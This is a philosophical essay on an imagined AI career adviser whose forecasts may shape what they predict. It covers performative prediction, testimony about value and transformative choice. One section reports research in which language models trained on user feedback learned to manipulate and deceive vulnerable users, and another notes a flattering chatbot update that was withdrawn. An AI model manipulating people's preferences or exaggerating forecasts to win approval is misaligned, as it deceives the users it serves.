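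If the forecast's only effect is to get Mara to enrol, it is as good a guide as before, because it predicted how she would rate nursing if she retrained. An adviser might also predict the choice itself and tell her, "You will retrain." *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a tension: someone who is deciding should treat the choice as hers to make, but a responsible person also predicts her own weaknesses so she can plan around them. So Mara should take seriously a warning that she tends to give up on courses halfway through, but being told that she will retrain gives her no reason to do it.

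The other two effects are harder to tell apart. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, separate them with the example of a teacher who hears that a pupil will succeed. The teacher may set the pupil harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more, or she may teach as usual and mark the pupil's essays more kindly. The pupil gets high marks either way. Mara both lives through the years and rates them, so her rating in year five won't show whether the forecast made those years better or made her view them more generously.

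### Two forecasts, both accurate

Suppose Mara would rate her life as a nurse at 3 if the adviser forecast anything below 5, and at 8 if it forecast 5 or more. Forecasts of 3 and 8 would both be exactly right, and any other forecast would be wrong. If the adviser forecast 4, for example, she would end up at 3. The adviser therefore can't use accuracy to choose between forecasting 3 and forecasting 8.

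Saying 8 seems right if the higher forecast would give her better years, but the adviser would then be picking an outcome for her and presenting it as a discovery. If it said 3, she would compare that with the 6 she expects from accountancy and stay where she is, and nobody would find out that she could have been at 8.

Economists studied a version of this problem in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether anyone could publish a correct forecast of a price when sellers would react to it, and Herbert Simon asked the same about election polls. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions. For ratings from 0 to 10, a graph shows why, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting rating up the side. A forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal, because there the rating equals the forecast. The curve can't be below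 the diagonal at a forecast of 0 or above it at 10, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

This guarantees at least one correct forecast but doesn't rule out several. The guarantee holds only if the curve has no breaks. Suppose high hopes would leave Mara disappointed, so that she would end up at 3 after hearing a forecast of 5 or more, and at 8 after hearing anything lower. Then no forecast is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may also fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

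Even if a correct forecast exists, the adviser may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know how far people will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. Mara's adviser has the same problem. Suppose her outcome depends on whether she expects at least 5. If she privately expects a 1 and gives the adviser's forecast of 8 half the weight, she will expect 4.5 and end up at 3, so the forecast will be wrong even though it would have been right if she had fully trusted it.

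How often two different forecasts could both be correct depends on how strongly people react to them. If Mara's eventual rating were 3 plus half the forecast, only a forecast of 6 would be correct. For two forecasts to be correct, her rating must rise faster than the forecast over some part of the scale. That could happen if a discouraging forecast made her quit and an encouraging one kept her going, but a slight change in her mood wouldn't be enough.

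### Why accuracy rewards exaggeration

Computer scientists call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts he may default, and so makes default more likely. They call a forecasting model stable if it fits the data its own forecasts produce, so that retraining it on those data would not change it. A model is optimal if no other model would have a smaller error once each model's influence on people is taken into account.

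The two can differ, as an adaptation of one of their examples shows. Suppose steady-tempered accountants flourish as nurses 70 per cent of the time when the adviser forecasts a 50 per cent chance that they will, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that rate by a fifth of a point. A forecast's score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, with flourishing counted as 1 and not flourishing as 0.

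| Forecast chance of flourishing | Share who flourish | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

An adviser that starts at 50 per cent and keeps correcting itself would move to 70, then 74, and settle at 75, which is honest and stable. But it would get the lowest error by forecasting 83 per cent, which makes the true figure 77. The exaggeration makes the outcome a little more predictable, and this lowers the error by more than the inaccuracy raises it. If developers rewarded the adviser only for low error, and it could learn the effects of its own forecasts, they would be rewarding it for overstating Mara's chances.

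Stability isn't a safe standard either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes cases in which retraining settles on the forecast with the greatest error.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to the question from 1954 and proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react, provided it may randomize them. The disappointed version of Mara shows how this works and why it isn't much comfort. If the adviser tells 40 of 100 accountants like her 4.99 and the other 60 exactly 5, the 40 end up at 8 and the 60 at 3. The average outcome is 5, almost exactly the average forecast, but each forecast is wrong by two or three points.

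In Perdomo's own, more worrying example, people's chance of success follows the forecast to within one percentage point. In Mara's terms, if the adviser gives each of 1,000 accountants a 50 per cent chance of flourishing, about 510 do. If it forecasts 0 per cent, 10 do, and if it forecasts 100 per cent, 990 do. All three forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated. The forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent also have the same squared error, 0.01, so a score for accuracy can't distinguish an adviser that helps almost everyone flourish from one that prevents almost everyone from flourishing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, likewise separates the need for accuracy from the wish to steer people towards a particular outcome.

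### How a good record hides the effect

People usually check a forecaster by comparing its forecasts with what happened. King and Mertens argue that this check fails for self-fulfilling forecasts, because the forecaster's mistakes produce no sign of error. They imagine two police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. Unknown to either, a software bug has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime than they otherwise would have, so the predictions look accurate. The other changes which officers patrol those areas, but not how many. She soon notices that the predictions don't match the crime figures and can look for the fault.

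An adviser could build a record like the first captain's. Suppose it picked accountants at random and told each of them that they would love nursing. If hearing this brought 80 per cent of them to an 8, its forecast of 0.8 would be perfectly calibrated, though it knew nothing about any of them. It could even pass the harder test of naming beforehand the 20 in every 100 who will be disappointed, by telling 20 people chosen at random that they would hate the work. If they then did hate it, the adviser would seem to understand them individually.

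Low forecasts are especially hard to check. King and Mertens discuss patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patient dies, and the prediction counts as correct. In a post about their work on such cases, Mertens, King and colleagues write that false predictions go undetected because the feedback always confirms them. Accountants who hear a forecast of 3 and never retrain would likewise provide no evidence against it, and the adviser's record would consist only of people it had encouraged.

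Mara's satisfaction would then make the problem worse by increasing other people's trust in the adviser, and so the influence of its next forecasts. If its developers also added her 8 to the training data, the adviser would treat an effect of its own forecast as evidence about nursing. It would be hard to hold anyone responsible for the result, because the developers could say that their system only predicted it and Mara could say that she only relied on the prediction.

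### What experiments have found

The most direct evidence that predictions change liking comes from recommender systems. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In the first two, people saw a rating that a system had supposedly predicted for them, watched a television programme and rated it immediately afterwards. Their ratings moved towards the number they had seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The effect was roughly linear and depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

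*Reducing Recommender System Biases*, a 2019 follow-up by the same group, gives an idea of the size of the effect. The researchers raised or lowered a real system's predictions before showing them to people. When the display combined stars with a number, people's ratings averaged 0.60 of a star above the system's original prediction if they had seen a raised one, and 0.39 below if they had seen a lowered one, a difference of about one star. None of the seven displays the team tried removed the effect.

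Adomavicius and colleagues also found that graphical displays reduced the effect, and that part of it arose because people saw the prediction on the same scale they later used for their rating. So some of the shift probably reflects how people filled in the scale rather than how much they enjoyed the programme. Mara's adviser uses a ten-point scale for both its forecast and her later rating, so her rating could be distorted in the same way. In year five, the adviser could ask her whether she would choose nursing again, which would at least avoid reusing the scale.

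In 2014 the dating site OkCupid disclosed an experiment on its users. The site normally showed each pair a match percentage calculated from their answers to questions, but it showed some pairs with a true match of 30 per cent a figure of 90 per cent. According to a post by Christian Rudder, one of its founders, 17 per cent of first messages between these pairs led to a conversation of at least four messages. The rate was 10 per cent for pairs who were correctly shown 30 per cent, and 20 per cent for pairs who were correctly shown 90. People therefore behaved more like good matches when they were told they were good matches. But four messages are weak evidence of liking, and the experiment didn't show whether any of these pairs were still glad to have met a year later.

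False forecasts can also affect the body. In a 2019 study, Bradley Turnwald and colleagues tested people's genes and then gave them randomly assigned results. One experiment, with 116 people, looked at a gene linked to exercise capacity, and another, with 107, looked at a gene linked to feeling full. People told they had the unfavourable version of the exercise gene did worse on a treadmill than before. People told they had the protective version of the fullness gene felt fuller after a meal and produced about two and a half times as much of a fullness hormone as before. On some measures, what people were told had a larger effect than their actual gene. Generous self-ratings can't explain the physical changes, so expectations can change the experience itself. But the researchers measured these changes only during a run or shortly after a meal.

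Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall*, found that telling people their scores from a faulty algorithm moved their behaviour towards the scores. This is further evidence about behaviour, but it doesn't show that people's preferences changed.

In a famous school experiment published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked about a fifth of a school's pupils at random and told their teachers that a test showed these pupils were about to make unusual progress. Eight months later, they had gained significantly more on an IQ test than the others. Later researchers have disputed how large such effects usually are. The experiment also gave the forecast to the teachers and measured only test scores, so it doesn't show that a forecast can change the preferences of the person who hears it.

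None of these experiments measured a lasting change in preferences. The nearest evidence comes from a 2018 study that used a different method. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people for their political views and secretly reversed some of their answers. People corrected only about half of the changes. When asked again a week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those whom the researchers had asked to give reasons for those answers. This suggests that Mara might adopt a predicted preference more fully if she had to explain it to her family. But the false answers were about people's existing views, and a week is much shorter than five years.

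It is therefore hard to say how much a forecast would affect Mara's rating in year five. Someone who has just watched a television programme has little else to go on, whereas a nurse has hundreds of shifts that could contradict what she expected. But a small early effect could grow if it made her work harder in her first months and her patients were grateful. The experiments give reason to suspect that the forecast will have some effect, but they don't support one nearly as large as a jump from 3 to 8.

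### When later approval is the goal

So far the adviser has influenced Mara by accident. If its developers rewarded it for her later approval, it would have an incentive to influence her deliberately. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur needs at least three steps to gain by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. If it counts only his final verdict on everything that happened, it gains after one step, because the new Bob approves even of the conspiracy theory that the old Bob hated.

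Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, including changing the judge's preferences, so a system can learn to do this without intending to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and say which they prefer, resembles scoring by the final verdict. They suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

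Changing when the adviser gets its reward doesn't reliably solve this. If Mara rated the adviser straight after the conversation, it wouldn't have time to reshape her values, but it would gain from an exciting forecast that she later regretted believing. Carroll and colleagues make this point with clickbait, which earns a click now but loses the reader's trust later. A system that looks further ahead would learn to avoid clickbait, but would also have time for slower kinds of influence. An adviser rated after five years could earn a high rating by finding Mara a good job, or by gradually persuading her to expect less from life.

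In a later paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, which would make the manipulation hard to notice in a general check. Extra safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

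A milder case occurred outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it made the model too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

Both cases show that training for approval produces behaviour that earns approval without serving the person, and changing someone's preferences would be another way to do that. Neither case shows a system changing what real people care about to make them easier to please. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and flattery can win someone's approval without changing their values.

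### Could the adviser avoid influencing her?

The simplest precaution is to withhold the forecast. The adviser could write down its prediction for each accountant who retrains, seal it, and compare it with the person's rating five years later. If the predictions were still accurate, that couldn't be because people had heard them. Developers could test an adviser this way before releasing it, but a sealed forecast doesn't help someone who wants advice. If the adviser recommended nursing but kept the forecast secret, Mara would still infer that the predicted rating was higher than 6. Once the adviser starts telling people its forecasts, their ratings may differ from the ones it predicted accurately in secret.

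Researchers could measure that difference by randomising who hears the forecast. King and Mertens note that control groups can expose self-fulfilling forecasts, though people often need a forecast before anyone can run such a study. Researchers could take accountants who had already enrolled in nursing courses, tell half of them their forecasts and keep the other half's sealed. Since everyone would already have made the choice, any difference in their later ratings would come from changed expectations or interpretations. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as in Mara's forecast, the researchers would need about 160 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point effect. They would also have to follow up people who quit, because a discouraging forecast might cause some to leave.

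This would be feasible, if slow, but it would give only an average effect. To find out whether Mara faces the choice between 3 and 8, researchers would have to give similar people different forecasts, including some the researchers believed were false. OkCupid could do this with match scores, but telling a contented nurse that she will be miserable would be much harder to justify. Researchers could also interview people about their shifts during the five years, or look at their sleep and sick leave. If those who had heard the forecast gave higher ratings but slept no better than the others and described equally bad weeks, the forecast had probably changed how they judged their lives more than their day-to-day experience.

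The adviser could then tell Mara what would happen if nobody gave her a forecast. Suppose nurses who never heard one averaged 6.6 and those who did averaged 7.2. Mara would know that hearing the forecast accounted for 0.6 of her expected rating, and that nursing would still beat the 6 from accountancy without it. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that ordinary records can't provide this comparison because they show how well forecasts fit the data they helped produce, not what data different forecasts would have produced. The adviser would therefore need results from sealed forecasts before it could honestly tell her this.

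It would also have to specify what "nobody gave her a forecast" means. It could mean that Mara became a nurse without hearing a number, or that she never met the adviser and stayed an accountant. Carroll and colleagues make the second kind of comparison, defining influence relative to how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. That works as a definition, but it can't be used to tell whether the influence is bad because, as they point out, preferences don't always develop well when left alone.

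In the two-forecast case, the adviser could tell Mara that she will end up at 8 if she expects at least 5, and at 3 if she doesn't. King and Mertens argue that once everyone involved knows that a prediction works by being believed, it no longer functions as a prediction. Mara would have to decide what to expect, and the evidence would support either expectation equally well. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James defended choosing the hopeful belief when holding it can help make it true. Mara may not be able to expect an 8 just because it would be useful, but she would know that the adviser hadn't discovered a fixed fact about her.

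The forecast for accountancy may need the same treatment. The adviser predicted a 6 for a contented accountant who had never thought of doing anything else. If Mara stays, she will do so having heard that she would probably have been happier working in a hospice. This might not bother her, or it might make every dull afternoon seem like evidence that she chose wrongly. If it lowered her rating to 5, the adviser would have made staying worse by telling her about the alternative, and her regret would seem to confirm its advice.

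## Is taking advice about value worse than taking advice about fact?

Most people would believe a stranger on a railway platform who said that the next train leaves at 9.40. It would be odd to believe the same stranger as readily about eating meat being wrong, or a painting in a nearby gallery being beautiful, even if the stranger was right. Mara's adviser makes both kinds of statement. Its forecast of an 8 is like the train time, since it predicts something that will or won't happen. But its recommendation of nursing suggests that a nurse's life is worth having. If people shouldn't take anyone's word for that sort of claim, Mara has to judge it for herself, however reliable the forecast is.

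Pessimists about testimony hold that accepting moral or aesthetic judgments on someone's word is defective in a way that accepting ordinary facts is not. Optimists deny this. In 2007 Robert Hopkins distinguished two versions of pessimism. In the first, testimony can't provide moral knowledge, perhaps because there is none to pass on; in the second, it can, but people shouldn't use it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys explanations of both kinds. The second version is more troubling for Mara, because finding a better adviser wouldn't answer it.

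### Knowing that without knowing why

Alison Hills's best-known example, from a 2009 paper, concerns Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but argues that she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding why an act is wrong means being able to follow an explanation of it, give one in your own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, in this case and in similar ones. Eleanor would have to ask her friend again to find out whether it is wrong to eat eggs or wear leather shoes.

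Hills thinks this matters because people should be able to justify themselves to others, and because an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. She also thinks it matters to character. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of the virtuous person as "her own moral compass", whereas Eleanor has access only to someone else's.

Sarah McGrath, also writing in 2009, focused on what she calls pure moral deference. If Eleanor's friend had worked in a slaughterhouse, Eleanor might defer to her because she knew more about how animals die there, which would be ordinary deference about facts. In the pure case, Eleanor knows everything her friend knows about farming and still takes her friend's word for the moral conclusion. McGrath is puzzled that this seems so strange. If moral questions have correct answers, some people are presumably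 better at finding them, and asking those people should be as sensible as asking a chemist about chemistry.

Part of the explanation may be that moral expertise is hard to check. If a forecaster promises sun and it rains, people can see that the forecast was wrong, but a bad moral adviser can go on for years without any event showing as clearly that the advice was wrong.

Hopkins's own proposal is a norm that nobody has the right to a moral belief unless she grasps the moral grounds for it. This is harsher than it sounds, because a man who knows he is prejudiced, and that his sister judges people more fairly, could not simply adopt her view of a neighbour. He would have to work through her reasons with the same prejudiced mind, or have no view.

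For art, the usual explanation is the acquaintance principle, which the philosopher Richard Wollheim stated in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980). He held that a judgment of aesthetic value has to rest on first-hand experience of the object, and that people can pass on such judgments only within very narrow limits. He didn't think moral knowledge was restricted in this way. The contrast makes some sense, because a person can work out that a betrayal was wrong without having witnessed it, but no description can show her that a painting is graceful. Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, considers whether the two puzzles have one source, since both concern what it is for something to be good.

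Mara's question partly resembles both aesthetic and moral questions. The value of a nurse's life seems to depend on experience, as a painting's does, but people can also give reasons for it, as they can for a moral view.

### Good advice from other people

Optimists point out that sensible people often ask for moral advice. Paulina Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that moral testimony doesn't deserve its bad reputation. Someone angry with her brother may be the worst person to judge what she owes him, and if she knows this, it is responsible to ask a level-headed friend. On this view, examples like Eleanor's mislead because they involve a large public controversy, on which one friend's opinion would be weak evidence even if the question were purely factual.

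Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, describes Kevin, a university teacher who can't decide whether to fail a student who has had trouble at home and hasn't handed in the main paper. He emails Lois, a more experienced colleague, who is in a hurry and replies only that it would be wrong to fail the student. Harman says Kevin now knows this, although Lois gave no argument. In another of her cases, a professor thinks black students were silly to occupy the university president's office until one of them tells him how often they face racist remarks and says the protest was right. The professor would be less morally sensitive if he insisted on his own judgment, because the student has experience that he lacks.

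Harman accepts that Kevin's act may have less moral worth if he passes the student only because Lois told him to, but this is compatible with his knowing what to do. Richard Chappell adds in a blog post, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), that Kevin had no understanding to lose, because he didn't know the answer before he asked, and that he can still think about the reasons afterwards.

This seems right for a single question. It is less reassuring if asking becomes a habit, since someone who emails Lois every week may never learn to judge such cases, and Lois will eventually retire.

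The acquaintance principle also looks weaker once we separate believing from asserting. Many people who have never been to India believe that the Taj Mahal is beautiful and book flights because of that belief. They would sound odd only if they said "It's so beautiful" as though they had seen it. C. Thi Nguyen suggested in 2020 that people prefer to judge art for themselves because they value the activity of engaging with it, much as they value solving a crossword more than reading the answers. If so, the reason it seems odd to defer about a painting has little bearing on Mara's choice. Choosing a career isn't an activity people do for its own sake, so advice wouldn't spoil it, and if she retrains she will have years to engage with the work.

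Pessimists have found something that deference leaves out, but they haven't shown that acting on good advice is irrational. They have also mostly discussed people who could have done better by thinking harder, such as Eleanor, who could have spent an afternoon reading about farming. Mara isn't deferring out of laziness, since she could read about hospices for a year and still not know what it's like to work in one.

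### Cecile and the mysterious boxes

Harman had already applied this debate to Paul's problem in 2015. She argues, as Dougherty and colleagues do with their Mystery Closet, that people can know how valuable an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Her version has two boxes. Everyone who opens the first seems to live a more fulfilling life afterwards, while opening the second makes everyone lastingly less happy. Testimony can therefore warn people against an unknown experience as well as recommend one.

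Harman's next example is a woman called Cecile, who can't imagine being as devoted to anyone as parents seem to be to their children, and who is puzzled when parents ask what she does with all her free time. Harman thinks Cecile can still learn what parenthood would be worth to her by asking parents, and people who have lived long lives without children, what has been good and bad about their lives.

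Cecile might also have a "trusted advisor", who tells her that most people find parenthood worth having and that it makes life richer for most people with her personality type and in her situation. If the adviser is right and she has good reason to trust the adviser, then barring some unusual accident she knows that what she was told is true and can rationally decide to have a child. Mara's adviser is very similar, but predicts only how people will rate their lives, not whether their lives will be richer.

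Harman argues that Cecile's failure to picture herself as a parent doesn't show that she is unsuited to it. She says that many people, stereotypically men, have children because others tell them it will be worth the sacrifices, although they can't picture it and don't yet want it, and that many of them end up loving it. She also allows that Cecile may hear too little about postpartum depression or the difficulties of breastfeeding. Missing information could make Cecile's decision worse but not irrational, because rationality depends on the evidence a person has.

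Harman calls this a kind of moral testimony, which is a little misleading because Cecile is asking what would be good for her, not what she owes anyone. Hills's concern about moral worth therefore has much less force here, just as we don't give a patient less credit for getting well if she took her doctor's word about the treatment.

### What Paul says in reply

Paul's earlier answer to Harman, that someone who has brought up a younger sibling may already have been transformed, leaves open how much experience is enough. *Transformative experiences* (2015), a published conversation with Paul and the psychologist Paul Bloom, gives a stricter answer. Babysitting or having nieces wouldn't make parenthood less transformative, because forming an attachment to a child is what transforms a parent, and the attachment depends partly on which child it turns out to be.

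Paul has two replies about testimony, and a good forecast affects them differently. One, quoted from her book in *Transformative Decision* (2018), is that people can't rely on testimony because experiences vary widely and current science doesn't predict how a given individual will respond. This objection is about the quality of the evidence, so an adviser that could predict individual responses would answer it.

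The other reply would hold however good the evidence became. In her 2019 reply to her critics, Paul says a transformative choice is about what kind of person to be, and neither experts nor other people should decide this for someone. She wants the chooser to decide "knowledgably, with understanding". She also distinguishes a person who turns down expert advice out of gut feeling from one who sees what the new life would involve and rejects it.

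That sounds much like Hills. Paul and Hills both accept that testimony can tell a person which option is better, and both say that she lacks understanding if she has nothing else to go on. But they mean different things by understanding. Eleanor lacks a grasp of reasons, which her friend could provide in a long enough conversation. According to Paul, Mara lacks knowledge of what the life is like, and no conversation could give her that. Paul can't be requiring this knowledge, since nobody facing a transformative choice could have it and she thinks people can make these choices well. She must mean an understanding of what kind of choice it is. Mara can have that understanding, because she can know that nursing would change what she cares about while taking the adviser's word for how she would rate the result.

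Paul even recommends some deference. She suspects that we treat people unjustly when we can't imagine their experiences, and says we should give their judgments more weight than our own imagination would support. Her advice was about understanding other people's suffering, but it seems to apply to a nurse's testimony about nursing too.

### Three things the adviser might say

How much of this debate applies to Mara depends on what the adviser tells her. The adviser could say any of the following, all of which would probably sound like encouragement in conversation.

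| Sentence | What it is about | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "You will report being satisfied." | What Mara will say | Ask her in five years |
| "You will come to value this." | What Mara will care about | Ask her, and see what she gives up for it |
| "This is worth valuing." | Whether it would be right to care | Examine the reasons for caring |

"You will report being satisfied" is a factual prediction, and believing it is no stranger than believing someone who tells you when a train leaves. "You will come to value this" is also factual, although it contains the word "value". An anthropologist can report that a community values revenge without approving of revenge. Of these three claims, pessimism about testimony applies only to "This is worth valuing", which is a judgment about whether people have good reason to care about something.

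The prediction about Mara's reports supports the prediction about her values only if what she says will reflect what she cares about. It might instead reflect her reluctance to admit a mistake. The prediction about her values supports the claim about worth only if she would come to care about nursing because it deserves it, and not from habit or attachment.

Suppose Mara thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a nurse's life would be better for her than the one she has, and a 90 per cent chance that she would come to value it if it were better. She then learns that she will certainly value it. If people rarely come to value a life that is worse for them, say 30 per cent of the time, this should raise her 50 per cent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. But if people grow attached to almost any life they settle into, and come to value a worse one 80 per cent of the time, the same information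 should raise it only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 per cent.

She can't tell from the adviser's record of correct predictions which of these figures to use. To find out how often people come to value lives that are worse for them, someone would first have to judge which lives are worse without relying on how the people living them feel.

"You'll come to appreciate the quiet shifts" sounds like a prediction, but nobody can appreciate what has no merit, so the sentence also implies that the quiet shifts are good. "You'll discover how much this matters" and "you'll realise what you were missing" do the same. An adviser with evidence only about ratings could make a claim about worth just by using a verb like "appreciate", and Mara would probably not notice.

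"This is worth valuing" is also ambiguous. Hardly anyone doubts that caring for dying people is worth valuing in some way, and Mara already knows this. She needs to know whether it's worth giving up her present life for. If the adviser gets her to agree to the weaker claim and then recommends retraining, it has used her agreement to support a much stronger one.

Harman recommends asking human witnesses why they judge their lives to be better. A mother who has compared what she gained with what she lost deserves more trust than one who is mainly glad that her own child exists. Mara can ask the adviser the same question. If it only repeated the 8, that would show it had no basis for a claim about worth.

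### Could the adviser explain it to her?

A better adviser would give reasons. It might tell Mara that experienced nurses become good at staying calm with frightened people, and that many of them think this is the most useful thing they have ever learned. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that testimony can pass on moral reasons and that people can then act for those reasons. If Eleanor's friend tells her how pigs suffer, Eleanor can give up bacon for the pigs' sake and not merely because her friend said so. Hills agrees that a friend can pass on the reasons, but denies that this is enough for Eleanor to act for them, because she may still not understand them.

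Mara might learn more from a conversation with the adviser than from a verdict. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Kenneth Boyd argues that testimony can provide moral understanding if the speaker and hearer work together, but not if the hearer merely defers. Mara could put the nurses' reason in her own words and let the adviser correct her. She could then apply it to a new case, such as a patient who keeps asking whether he is getting better when he isn't. If she could say what a good nurse would do and why, she would have some of the abilities that make up understanding, according to Hills.

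But some of the reasons may be impossible to understand without the experience. Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's account can't explain why first-personal experience is important for moral understanding. Paul imagines you telling a veteran that you know what it was like to fight in Vietnam because you have seen a graphic film about it. She expects the veteran to object, and thinks you would sense that his objection was reasonable. Harman is more hopeful, because she thinks people are good at describing their experiences and can convey much of them to others.

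They may be talking about different parts of the same understanding. From stories and explanations, Mara could learn what nurses care about and why a decent person might care about it. She probably couldn't learn how much it would matter to her compared with a free evening, because people seem to learn that by doing the work. But a forecast that already counts the lost evenings is evidence about this. She would need the reasons to say what was good about the life, and the forecast's rating to be surer how much those reasons matter. With both, she would understand her choice about as well as many people understand why they got married.

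### Does it matter that the adviser is artificial?

Most of the pessimists' complaints apply to human advisers as well as machines. Eleanor would understand no more from asking a priest than from asking a chatbot, and Hopkins's norm would forbid both. Philosophers who propose artificial moral advisers have worried about these complaints from the start. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a system that would apply the user's own moral principles more consistently than she can. That turns a question about what is right into a more factual one about what her principles imply. But it would give limited help to Mara, whose principles may be different in five years. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, which would question the user's reasoning instead of giving verdicts. This answers Hills better, but questioning would not tell Mara what she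 would think of nursing once she was doing it.

Unlike Lois, an artificial adviser has no life of its own to draw on, or at least none like a nurse's. On Wollheim's principle, a system that has never experienced a painting can't judge its beauty. But even if Mara's adviser can't judge a nurse's life for itself, it could pass on what nurses have found, because a speaker can sometimes pass on knowledge she doesn't have. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a teacher rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because it is on the syllabus, and her pupils learn that humans evolved.

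The adviser is harder to question than a nurse, though. When Mara asks a nurse why the work is worth doing, she hears the reasons of someone who has done it, even if the nurse doesn't know herself perfectly. When she asks the adviser, it may produce a fluent explanation that played no part in its prediction and that no actual nurse would give. Harman's test, which is to ask about the reasons behind a judgment, is much less useful if the adviser made up the reasons afterwards.

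Fluency also makes it hard to tell whether an adviser has any moral expertise. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. These ratings don't establish that the advice was right. In another 2025 paper, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice. That distrust may not be wise either, since the advice was the same.

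People can't always rely on everyday experience to see through bad advice about value. Harman (2019) tentatively proposes that moral testimony can give people knowledge but can't justify a false moral belief, because everyday life provides so much evidence of the moral truth. For example, a member of a Mafia family who believes that only loyalty matters still knows from his own pain that pain is bad. Even if Harman is right, such evidence wouldn't protect Mara from mistaken advice about hospice nursing. She knows from everyday life that the dying deserve care, but that experience gives her little evidence about whether she would be better off providing it.

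Responsibility is another difference. Hills asks in *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility* whether someone who trusts moral testimony can pass the blame, or the demand for a justification, back to the speaker. If Lois is wrong about the student, Kevin can at least send the head of department to her, and she will have to explain herself. Mara's business partner may reasonably want to know why she is leaving. If she answers that the system predicts she'd be happier, he has nobody to argue with, since the company that built it has no connection to him.

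None of this makes it wrong to rely on an artificial adviser for the forecast. But when the adviser says the life is worth valuing, Mara could ask it for the names of some nurses who thought so and some who didn't, and ring them.

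## What is left to discover if the adviser already knows?

Some of the nurses Mara rings may tell her that they can't explain the work and that she would have to do it to find out. Paul thinks this could be a reason to do it. In her book, she proposes that we make transformative choices "based on whether we want to discover who we'll become" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2017). She calls this discovery revelation. But Mara's adviser already claims to know how Mara would turn out, so there may be less for her to discover.

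### Choosing in order to find out

Paul keeps decision theory as it is and changes what the chooser assigns value to. McQueen gives the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering working in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. Julia can't tell what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she knows whether she values having new experiences and finding out how they change her. If she values these things, she can rationally go.

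By the same reasoning, Mara can already put a value on retraining. Let r be the value she places on discovering what it is like to be a nurse, with a nurse's preferences. She makes that discovery whether nursing goes well (probability p) or badly (probability 1 − p), so if she decides on this basis alone, retraining is worth p × r + (1 − p) × r = r. She should retrain if r is higher than the value she places on keeping her present life, and she can work that out without a forecast or a vivid imagination. Her wish to discover is also one of her present preferences, so she doesn't have to weigh her present self against a later one.

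Refusing works similarly. In her 2019 reply to her critics, Paul says that someone who decides against having children needn't claim to know what parenthood is like. They may prefer to keep their current life and remain who they are, at least for now. Paul adds that people sometimes accept unhappiness to stay themselves, like the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims "the right to be unhappy".

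### Prisons are new too

Because p drops out of the sum, r stays the same whether nursing has an 80 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of going well. In his 2015 review of Paul's book, Krister Bykvist describes discovery as valuable whether the experience is good or bad. But a long prison sentence would also be new to Mara and would probably change what she cares about. If she values discovery for its own sake, she seems to have as much reason to go to prison as to a hospice.

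Paul accepts part of this. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes her as saying that choices leading to hardship "are not without revelation", because the person finds out what it is like to live with them. That discovery may console the person afterwards, but it is a poor reason to choose hardship.

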